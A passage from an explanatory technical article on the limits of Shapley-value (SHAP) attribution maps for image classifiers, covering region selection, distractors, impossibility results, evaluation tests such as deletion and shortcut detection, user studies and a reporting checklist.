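Different methods can agree on an order that is wrong, as repeated runs can, and when they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which order is wrong. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they deal with such disagreement. Of the 14 who had encountered it at work, seven described personal rules of thumb and five had no clear answer.

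### Why the top k may not be the best k

Picking the parts with the highest scores can select duplicates and miss a better combination, as in the earlier game with the numbers 8, 8 and 3. Suppose the output is 0.6 if either of two duplicate parts is visible, plus 0.25 if a third part is visible. The duplicates score 0.3 each and the third part scores 0.25. Showing the top two gives an output of 0.6, but showing one duplicate and the third part gives 0.85.

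Now change the classifier so that the first two parts add 0.6 only when both are visible. The scores are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, but the best choice is different:

| The first two parts | Output when showing both | Output when showing one and the third | Fall from hiding both | Fall from hiding one and the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Both needed | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

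The pair of regions that raises the output most when shown lowers it least when hidden, and the two classifiers have the same scores. So "the two most important regions" has no single meaning, even when every score is exact.

Vermeire and Martens measured how often this kind of problem matters when the goal is to change the predicted class. Their method, SEDC, builds a set of segments to hide by repeatedly extending the set that lowers the class score most, until the predicted class changes. They then hid the same number of segments, choosing those with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The class changed in 61.90% of cases with SHAP and 48.70% with LIME.

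SEDC stops only when it has changed the class, so its results show that a sufficient set of that size existed for every image. In the other 38% of cases, SHAP's top segments were the wrong set for changing the class. Sampling error probably explains some of these failures, given how much the repeated runs differed, and interactions between segments could explain others.

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* takes interactions into account when selecting regions, as in the brown bear example. Its method rescales the scores so that they add up to the number of regions wanted, then picks the segment with the highest score. If that score is below 1, the method subtracts the shortfall from the scores of the remaining segments, half of it equally and half in proportion to their interaction with the chosen segment. Then it picks again.

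On 100 images with 250 requested SLIC segments, the paper compared ten regions selected this way with the ten highest-scoring regions. The selected regions had a total Shapley value 26.7% lower on average, and the total synergy among them was 89.3% lower. They were also less tightly clustered in the image.

As with the bear, these figures don't show that the regions work better for the classifier, and the three-part example shows the risk of assuming they do. The rescaled scores are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.59. After the method picks one of the first two parts, the other's score falls to 0.49 and the third part's to 0.51, so for both classifiers it picks the third part next. This pair gives the highest possible output, 0.85, when the first two parts are duplicates, but only 0.25 when both of the first two parts are needed. The method is better suited to giving a varied overview of the evidence than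 to finding the smallest set of regions that preserves a label.

### Regions that help in fragments but hurt in the full picture

A region can also rank high even though the full image would score higher without it. *Seeing Through Distractions*, a proposal from October 2026, calls such a region a contextual distractor. In one experiment, a network was trained on images of dogs and cats, with a red marker on every dog image and 30% of the cat images. On the cat images selected for analysis, the marker raised the cat logit when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when much of the cat was visible. The marker's Shapley value averages these two effects, so it can be positive.

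The paper proposes comparing Shapley values with the least core, another idea from game theory. Both sets of scores add up to the total change in v. The least core chooses scores that make the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, instead of averaging marginal contributions. A coalition's shortfall is v(S), measured from the blank image, minus the sum of its members' scores.

Suppose v is 0 for the blank image, 0.2 for a marker alone, 0.3 for either half of a cat, and 0.5 for one half with the marker. It is 1.0 for the whole cat and 0.9 for the whole cat with the marker. The Shapley values are 0.10 for the marker and 0.40 for each half, so the whole cat gets 0.80, which is 0.20 short of its value of 1.0. The least core reduces the largest shortfall to 0.15 by giving the marker 0.05 and the two halves 0.85 together.

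The marker's score is still positive, although removing the marker would raise the output. The least core also doesn't determine the order of the two halves, because each can score anything from 0.30 to 0.55 as long as the two scores add up to 0.85. A program needs an extra rule to choose one solution. For natural photographs, the paper uses the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which here gives each half 0.425.

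The paper tested this on photographs from Salient ImageNet, a dataset with annotations of features that may mislead a classifier. It used logits and a grid of 49 patches, so the results may differ for clustered segments. Shapley values gave more credit than the least core did to 82.5% of 354 distractor regions for a ResNet-50 and 80.6% of 108 for a vision transformer. For randomly placed control regions, the figures were 33.1% and 40.5%.

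In one photograph of a stove, the fire had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core value of 0.85. Adding the fire to a version of the photograph that already showed much of the scene lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80.

The paper kept only regions that helped on average when the rest of the picture gave weak evidence and hurt when it gave strong evidence, so the percentages don't show how common distractors are. A lower score for the distractor also doesn't make the least core's order correct, because the Shapley value accurately measures the average effect, including the help the fire gives when little else is visible.

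The least core is also hard to compute, because every coalition imposes a constraint and 49 patches form over 500 trillion coalitions. The experiments used a sample of these coalitions. The paper cites a companion study in which sampling made harmful features harder to identify.

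## Whether a high score shows what the classifier relies on

A person who sees one bright region on an attribution map and concludes that the classifier relies on it is reasoning roughly as follows:

1. This segment has the highest Shapley value.
2. A Shapley value is a segment's average effect on the class score in masked images.
3. The size of that average shows how much the classifier relies on the segment.
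4. So the classifier relies on this segment more than on any other.

Sampling error can make the ranking of segments wrong, and a different partition or background can change it. A segment's Shapley value is, by definition, the average change in the classifier's output when that segment is added. The weakest step is inferring from a high average that the classifier relies on the segment, and most of the published objections concern this inference.

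Part of the difficulty is that "relies on" has several meanings. It could mean that covering a dog's head lowers the probability of "dog", that changing the head slightly would lower it, or that replacing it with a cat's head would. The effect of covering the head is one of the marginal contributions that go into its Shapley value, but the calculation doesn't include the effects of the other two changes.

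### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that, for some questions about a model, scores like SHAP's are not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The theorem applies to a particular set of methods, models and questions.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, or efficient, if its scores add up to the total change in v. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties when it uses a fixed background or an average over backgrounds, and so does Integrated Gradients. The theorem doesn't cover SHAP values based on the conditional expectation, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

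For every behaviour the user wants to test, the class of models must include a model that behaves that way near the actual input and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and the scores do reveal how a linear model behaves.

The questions are whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output would change at all, when the feature moves only within a chosen distance of its current value. The background has to lie at least partly outside that range.

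The theorem applies to any rule for choosing between two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the scores alone. The rule's success rate on the rising model where it does worst, plus its success rate on the falling model where it does worst, is at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

A segment's score does not show how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the segment's brightness. Suppose a photograph consists of one segment with a brightness of 0.6, and the background used to replace it is black, with a brightness of 0. If the classifier's output is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for the black version, completeness fixes the segment's score at the difference, 0.8. Because the score depends only on those two outputs, it would be 0.8 whether the output stayed at 0.9 between brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.7, rose from 0.8 to 1.0, or fell from 1.0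 to 0.8. If the black version also gave 0.9, the score would be zero, even if the output changed steeply around 0.6.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give a similar example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). A model computes 2 − (x − 1)² from a single number x, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the data. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The average output is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. The output is already at its maximum, so any change to x would lower it, but someone who wants a higher output might take the large positive Shapley value as a reason to increase x.

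Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

An extension of the theorem covers groups of features, so merging pixels into segments doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also applies to larger changes, such as replacing the snow behind a wolf with grass. If hidden segments are black, the range can include both snow and grass as long as it excludes black.

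### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, and the networks that people train may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, they show that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's slope between a quarter and a half of the time. (Their proof needs the background to have a mean of zero, a condition missing from the statement. With a background fixed at 0.9 and quadratic polynomials, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.)

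They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five with tabular data and three with images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

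The image results provide little evidence about segments, because each feature was a single pixel and the experiments tested whether changing it slightly mattered. SHAP's image masker hides whole blocks of pixels, so it's poorly suited to that question. Removing an entire strawberry affects the classifier's output much more, and a map may well show that effect correctly. The experiments are better evidence against using a score to predict the effect of a small change.

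Two attribution methods could agree perfectly and both fail to answer the question, so the theorem does not imply that methods must disagree with one another, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's reading. The theorem also does not apply to the gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output reacts to sufficiently small changes.

They recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a model's reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Testing one particular replacement, such as grass instead of snow, takes only one query per replacement image.

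### When the average hides what happens in the photograph

Other objections concern the averaging. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent features, each with a mean of zero. If any feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so all the features get equal scores. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the larger feature raises the output to only 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the smaller one raises it to 2.

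They also question additivity, a rule used in Shapley's original uniqueness proof. It requires the scores for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the scores for each game. They see little reason to require this when a model is not itself a sum. The objection is weaker against Lundberg and Lee, whose theorem derives the same unique scores from consistency (with symmetry added) instead of additivity.

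Averaging can also give a segment a large score when hiding it would change nothing. Suppose an ultrasound image has two segments, a lesion and a shadow, and a network gives these probabilities of "benign":

| Visible segments | Probability of "benign" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.9 |
| shadow | 0.1 |
| lesion | 0.5 |
| lesion and shadow | 0.5 |

The high value for the blank image is plausible, since the ultrasound network in *LCE* also classified an all-black image as benign. The lesion lowers the probability by 0.4 when it appears alone and raises it by 0.4 when the shadow is also present, so its Shapley value is 0. The shadow lowers the probability by 0.8 when it appears alone and has no effect when the lesion is also present, so its value is −0.4. The map therefore shows only the shadow, even though hiding the shadow in the actual image would not change the probability and hiding the lesion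 would lower it from 0.5 to 0.1.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such cases exist for classifiers with any number of yes/no features above a small minimum. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In the ultrasound example, the lesion alone guarantees the prediction of 0.5, so the shadow is irrelevant in this sense. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that for any number of features from four up, some classifier gives an irrelevant feature the largest absolute score. These proofs use exact scores, so taking more samples would not fix the problem. The proofs define v as an average over all possible values of the missing features, but the ultrasound example shows that a fixed background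 can cause the same problem.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature can get the largest score even when it's useless both for explaining the prediction and for changing it. This is its answer to the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The paper also quotes an earlier justification of Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero.

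That justification is easy to misread because the rule covers only segments that never change v. The shadow changes v from 0.9 to 0.1 when the lesion is hidden. Its score is therefore correct as an average over masked images but misleading about what would change the output for this image.

It's unclear how often this happens. The proofs show that such classifiers exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of how common they are to future research. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) still concludes that we should expect the scores to mislead decision makers, which goes beyond the evidence in the case of image networks.

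Users of Kernel SHAP can check for the problem without extra queries. With 50 segments and 1,000 queries, the program has already run the classifier on every image in which only one segment is hidden. It could print each segment's Shapley value next to the fall in v from hiding that segment alone. For the lesion, the two numbers would be 0 and 0.4. A large gap means the segment's effect depends strongly on what else is visible.

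### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the fault lies in the usual value function, not in the Shapley value. They propose value functions that avoid all the known bad cases. *The Explanation Game* (2025) notes that one of these functions needs only a test of whether a given set of features is sufficient for the prediction. We can set v(S) to 1 if the visible segments guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the ultrasound example, v is 1 whenever the lesion is visible, so the lesion scores 1 and the shadow scores 0.

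This works well when each feature has a few possible values. It's harder to apply to photographs, because a hidden segment could contain anything. Pasting a large cat into the sky of a dog photograph, for example, could change the label. If some change to any one segment can change the label, only the complete photograph guarantees the prediction, and 50 segments each score 1/50. Létoffé and colleagues link their definition to adversarial examples, inputs altered to change a model's prediction. A usable version for photographs would have to limit what a hidden segment may contain, which brings back the need to choose a background.

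They also outline a simple change to the SHAP software that fixes some of the bad cases with almost no loss of speed. This change may be more practical for images, but it lacks the full guarantee.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a different problem, with generalizing from one network to others. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The proof is four lines long and has been verified in the proof checker Lean. Two segments of the same dog could easily swap ranks after retraining. This undermines a claim such as "networks recognize dogs by their heads" if the evidence comes from a single network, though it doesn't undermine a map of one fixed network.

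### Tests that mask the image again

The theory allows both good and bad maps, so researchers try to measure how good a given map is. Many use the deletion and insertion tests. Like SHAP, these tests need a filling for the hidden regions, and a map can score better if it was made with the same filling as the test.

For example, suppose a black cat fills half of a photograph and snow fills the other half. A classifier adds 0.6 to its output if the cat's segment is dark and 0.4 if the rest is light, so its output for the photograph is 1.

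| Filling | Cat's Shapley value | Snow's Shapley value | Output with only the cat hidden | Output with only the snow hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A deletion test that paints regions black gives a better score to the map made with black. In a photo of a black cat in snow, that map ranks the snow first, and painting the snow black lowers the output at once. The map made with white ranks the cat first and scores worse, because painting a black cat black changes nothing. Similarly, a test that paints regions white gives a better score to the map made with white. Each test therefore misses the same regions as the map that scores better on it, namely those that already match the fill colour.

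In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed a symmetric score that depends less on how deleted regions are filled in. Like Pihlgren and Främling's grade, it is the area under the deletion curve when the least important regions are deleted first, minus the area when the most important are deleted first.

Suppose a map's areas are 0.70 and 0.30 with a grey filling. A harsher filling lowers the output by a further 0.15 on average, whichever regions it covers, so the areas become 0.55 and 0.15. The map then seems twice as good on the ordinary deletion test, which uses only the second area, but the symmetric score, which is the difference between the two areas, stays at 0.40. The symmetric score also has a natural baseline of zero, which is the average score for random maps because a random order reversed is still a random order.

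The subtraction cancels only the damage that doesn't depend on which regions are hidden. In the cat example, the map made with black has a symmetric score of 0.2 when the test uses black and −0.3 when it uses white. The map made with white has a score of −0.2 when the test uses black and 0.3 when it uses white. The comparison would be fairer if the test were run with several fillings, including some that none of the maps used.

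Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how much the filling can matter. They scored three methods on handwritten digits, replacing pixels once with random noise and once with a blur. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency (the gradient) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

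Kernel SHAP ranked second with noise filling and last with blur filling, while relevance propagation went from last to first. Both fillings are common in the literature, so a researcher could pick whichever favours a preferred method without it looking unusual. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under many settings and averaging the ranks. This makes the result harder to manipulate, though the average still depends on which settings are included.

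A random order is a useful baseline, and some methods fail to beat it. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked pixels in ImageNet photographs and found that the performance of the network VGG-16 fell faster when they chose the pixels at random than when they used Grad-CAM's ranking. Random pixels are not a better explanation. They are scattered over the whole picture, so masking them probably disturbs every object a little, whereas Grad-CAM's top pixels lie close together. A fair baseline for a segment map is therefore a random order of the same segments.

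Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026), in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, used such a baseline for a network that identifies mineral grains under a microscope. They compared five attribution methods, none of them SHAP, with random removal of superpixels. The differences ranged from −0.043 to 0.057, and all 41 confidence intervals included zero. With only 30 grains, the test could have missed a real advantage, but without the intervals the best of the five methods might have looked better than random removal.

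Another test is to remove the top-ranked pixels from every training image and retrain the network, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar to it. If accuracy drops more than it does after removing random pixels, the map found useful information. But Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that the retrained network is not the one the map explains.

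### Overlap with the object

Tests that compare a map with an object's outline avoid masking, but they assume that the classifier uses the object. Wang and Wang show that correct maps can fail these tests when it doesn't. They trained a simple linear model to recognize handwritten digits, so they knew each pixel's exact contribution. They then changed the model so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel lay inside the digit's box fell from 100% to 0%, although the maps were correct both before and after the change.

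This example also depends on the choice of output. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the corner pixel matters for a map of one logit but not for a map of the probability or of the difference between two logits.

In another experiment, Wang and Wang made tiny changes to ImageNet photographs so that an untrained VGG-16 labelled 99.956% of them correctly. People can't see the changes, and the network had learned nothing about objects. Its Grad-CAM maps looked much less sensible than those of a trained network. In an outline test, this would count against Grad-CAM, even though the cause is the network's strange behaviour.

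Wang and Wang call a map "faithful" if it reflects how the model works and "plausible" if it matches what people expect. A faithful map is also plausible only if the model works as people expect, and users are often trying to find out whether it does. Arras and colleagues add that pointing to the middle of the picture does well on some outline tests, because photographers tend to put the object there.

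### Classifiers with a known answer

A stronger test uses a classifier whose evidence is known beforehand. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, comes close. It contains 10,000 computer-generated images, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, and about 140,000 questions about them. A simple question might ask for the colour of the small cube. The program that generated the question also records which object it is about, so the correct region is known exactly. Different questions about the same image have different correct regions, so a map that outlines everything can't score well.

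Arras and colleagues grade a map by how much of its total score falls on the target object and how many of its top-ranked pixels fall there. Unlike IoU, neither measure requires the map to cover the whole object. They compared ten methods, most of which use gradients or pass the output back through the network, but did not include SHAP over segments.

The benchmark partly assumes which objects the network relies on. The plain surface holds no clues, and the network answers the questions well, so it must get its information from the objects. But it could also use objects other than those the benchmark counts as relevant, for example to judge whether a cube is small. For SHAP, each object could be one segment, and hiding the other objects one at a time would show whether they affect the network's answer.

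Shortcuts in the training data offer another kind of known answer. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a procedure that looks for shortcuts across a whole dataset. It uses three networks. The first is the network under test, which might, for example, diagnose fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays and use the patient's sex as a shortcut. The second does the same task but was trained on data in which the diagnosis was about equally common in both sexes. The third predicts the patient's sex.

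OSCAR divides the images into regions, using a grid, SLIC superpixels or an anatomical atlas. It ranks the regions in each attribution map by their mean score, then takes each region's median rank across all the images. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's is, the tested network may be using sex as a shortcut. This comparison can work even when people can't see the relevant features.

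Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations followed the strength of the link between label and sex in the training data, as we would expect if the maps reflect reliance. Weakening the suspected regions in the test images also improved accuracy for the group on which the network performed worst, which is more direct evidence because it comes from changing the images. The correlations alone are weaker evidence, since two networks can both rank the middle of the face highly for unrelated reasons. OSCAR accepts maps from any attribution method, so its results depend on the quality of those maps.

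Researchers have also tested Shapley values on features they planted, such as the crosses in the h-Shap experiments and the red markers in *Seeing Through Distractions*. A test that only checks whether a map highlights the planted feature can be too lenient, because a map would pass by giving the red marker a positive score even in a picture where the marker lowered the cat logit.

Planting a shortcut, such as a marker, in the training data doesn't guarantee that the network learns it. A good test first adds the marker to new images, removes it from others, and measures how often the predicted label changes. It can then check whether SHAP ranks the marker's segment high in images where the marker changed the label and low where it didn't. Repeating the test with markers of different sizes and with segments that cut through them would show when SHAP misses a shortcut.

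### What people prefer and what helps them

Researchers often ask study participants which map they like, as *ShapBPT* and Knab and colleagues did. The answers measure how plausible a map is, not how faithful it is to what the classifier relies on.

To find out whether a map is useful, researchers have to give people a task with a right answer, such as predicting the classifier's output for a new image, spotting its mistakes, or finding a fault in it. The husky experiment used the last of these tasks, and its result was encouraging even though it had no comparison group.

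Kumar and colleagues report less encouraging results for SHAP from other studies. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists using tools that included the SHAP software. Many misunderstood the scores but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Both studies used tables of data, so neither shows how people perform with coloured segments.

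Even an accurate explanation can make a model's errors harder to notice. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) showed people the full workings of simple models, the participants became better at predicting what the models would do but worse at noticing large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Expectations can also distort judgment. Kumar and colleagues describe a company where managers declared a model useful because some of its top features matched their business intuition. A map that highlights the dog could reassure people in the same way, whether or not the classifier used the dog.

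A convincing study of SHAP maps would compare them with random or deliberately wrong maps drawn on the same segments. If people trust both kinds equally, their trust comes from the neat outlines. The scores are informative if people predict the classifier's behaviour better with the real maps.

### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attribution scores, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. In their image example, which explains a ResNet-50 with Integrated Gradients, all ten items fit into one paragraph. The table applies the checklist to the VGG16 demonstration with the apple and strawberries.

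| Item | What the demonstration specifies | What a report should add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | VGG16, trained on ImageNet; class probabilities | The class that each map explains |
| 2. Features and display | 50 requested SLIC segments | The number returned, compactness, sigma, software version and colour scale |
| 3. Reference | An all-white image | The reason for choosing white, and VGG16's output for the blank image |
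| 4. Value function | Hidden segments painted white | Whether another filling changes the top segments |
| 5. Sampling design | Kernel SHAP with 1,000 masked images | The feature selection setting, since many zeros may come from it |
| 6. Formal properties | Scores that add up to the change in output | That equal treatment of interchangeable segments holds only for exact scores |
| 7. Approximation error | The number of queries | The SHAP version, random seed, and error bars or repeated runs |
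| 8. Sanity check | None | A map for VGG16 with random weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | None | A deletion test against random orders, and the agreement between runs |
| 10. Known failures | None | White areas that can't score, unfamiliar masked images, and strawberries that share credit |

Since SLIC's borders don't depend on the network, the sanity check should compare the scores and not the pictures. Passing the check shows that the scores depend on what VGG16 learned, but not that they're correct.

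The checklist has no item for the conclusion drawn from the map, although the evidence needed depends on that conclusion. One masked image, which Kernel SHAP has already run, is enough to show that painting this strawberry white lowers the probability of "strawberry". Segment scores alone can't show that VGG16 recognizes the fruit by its seeds, because that requires new pictures without the seeds but with the same colour and shape.
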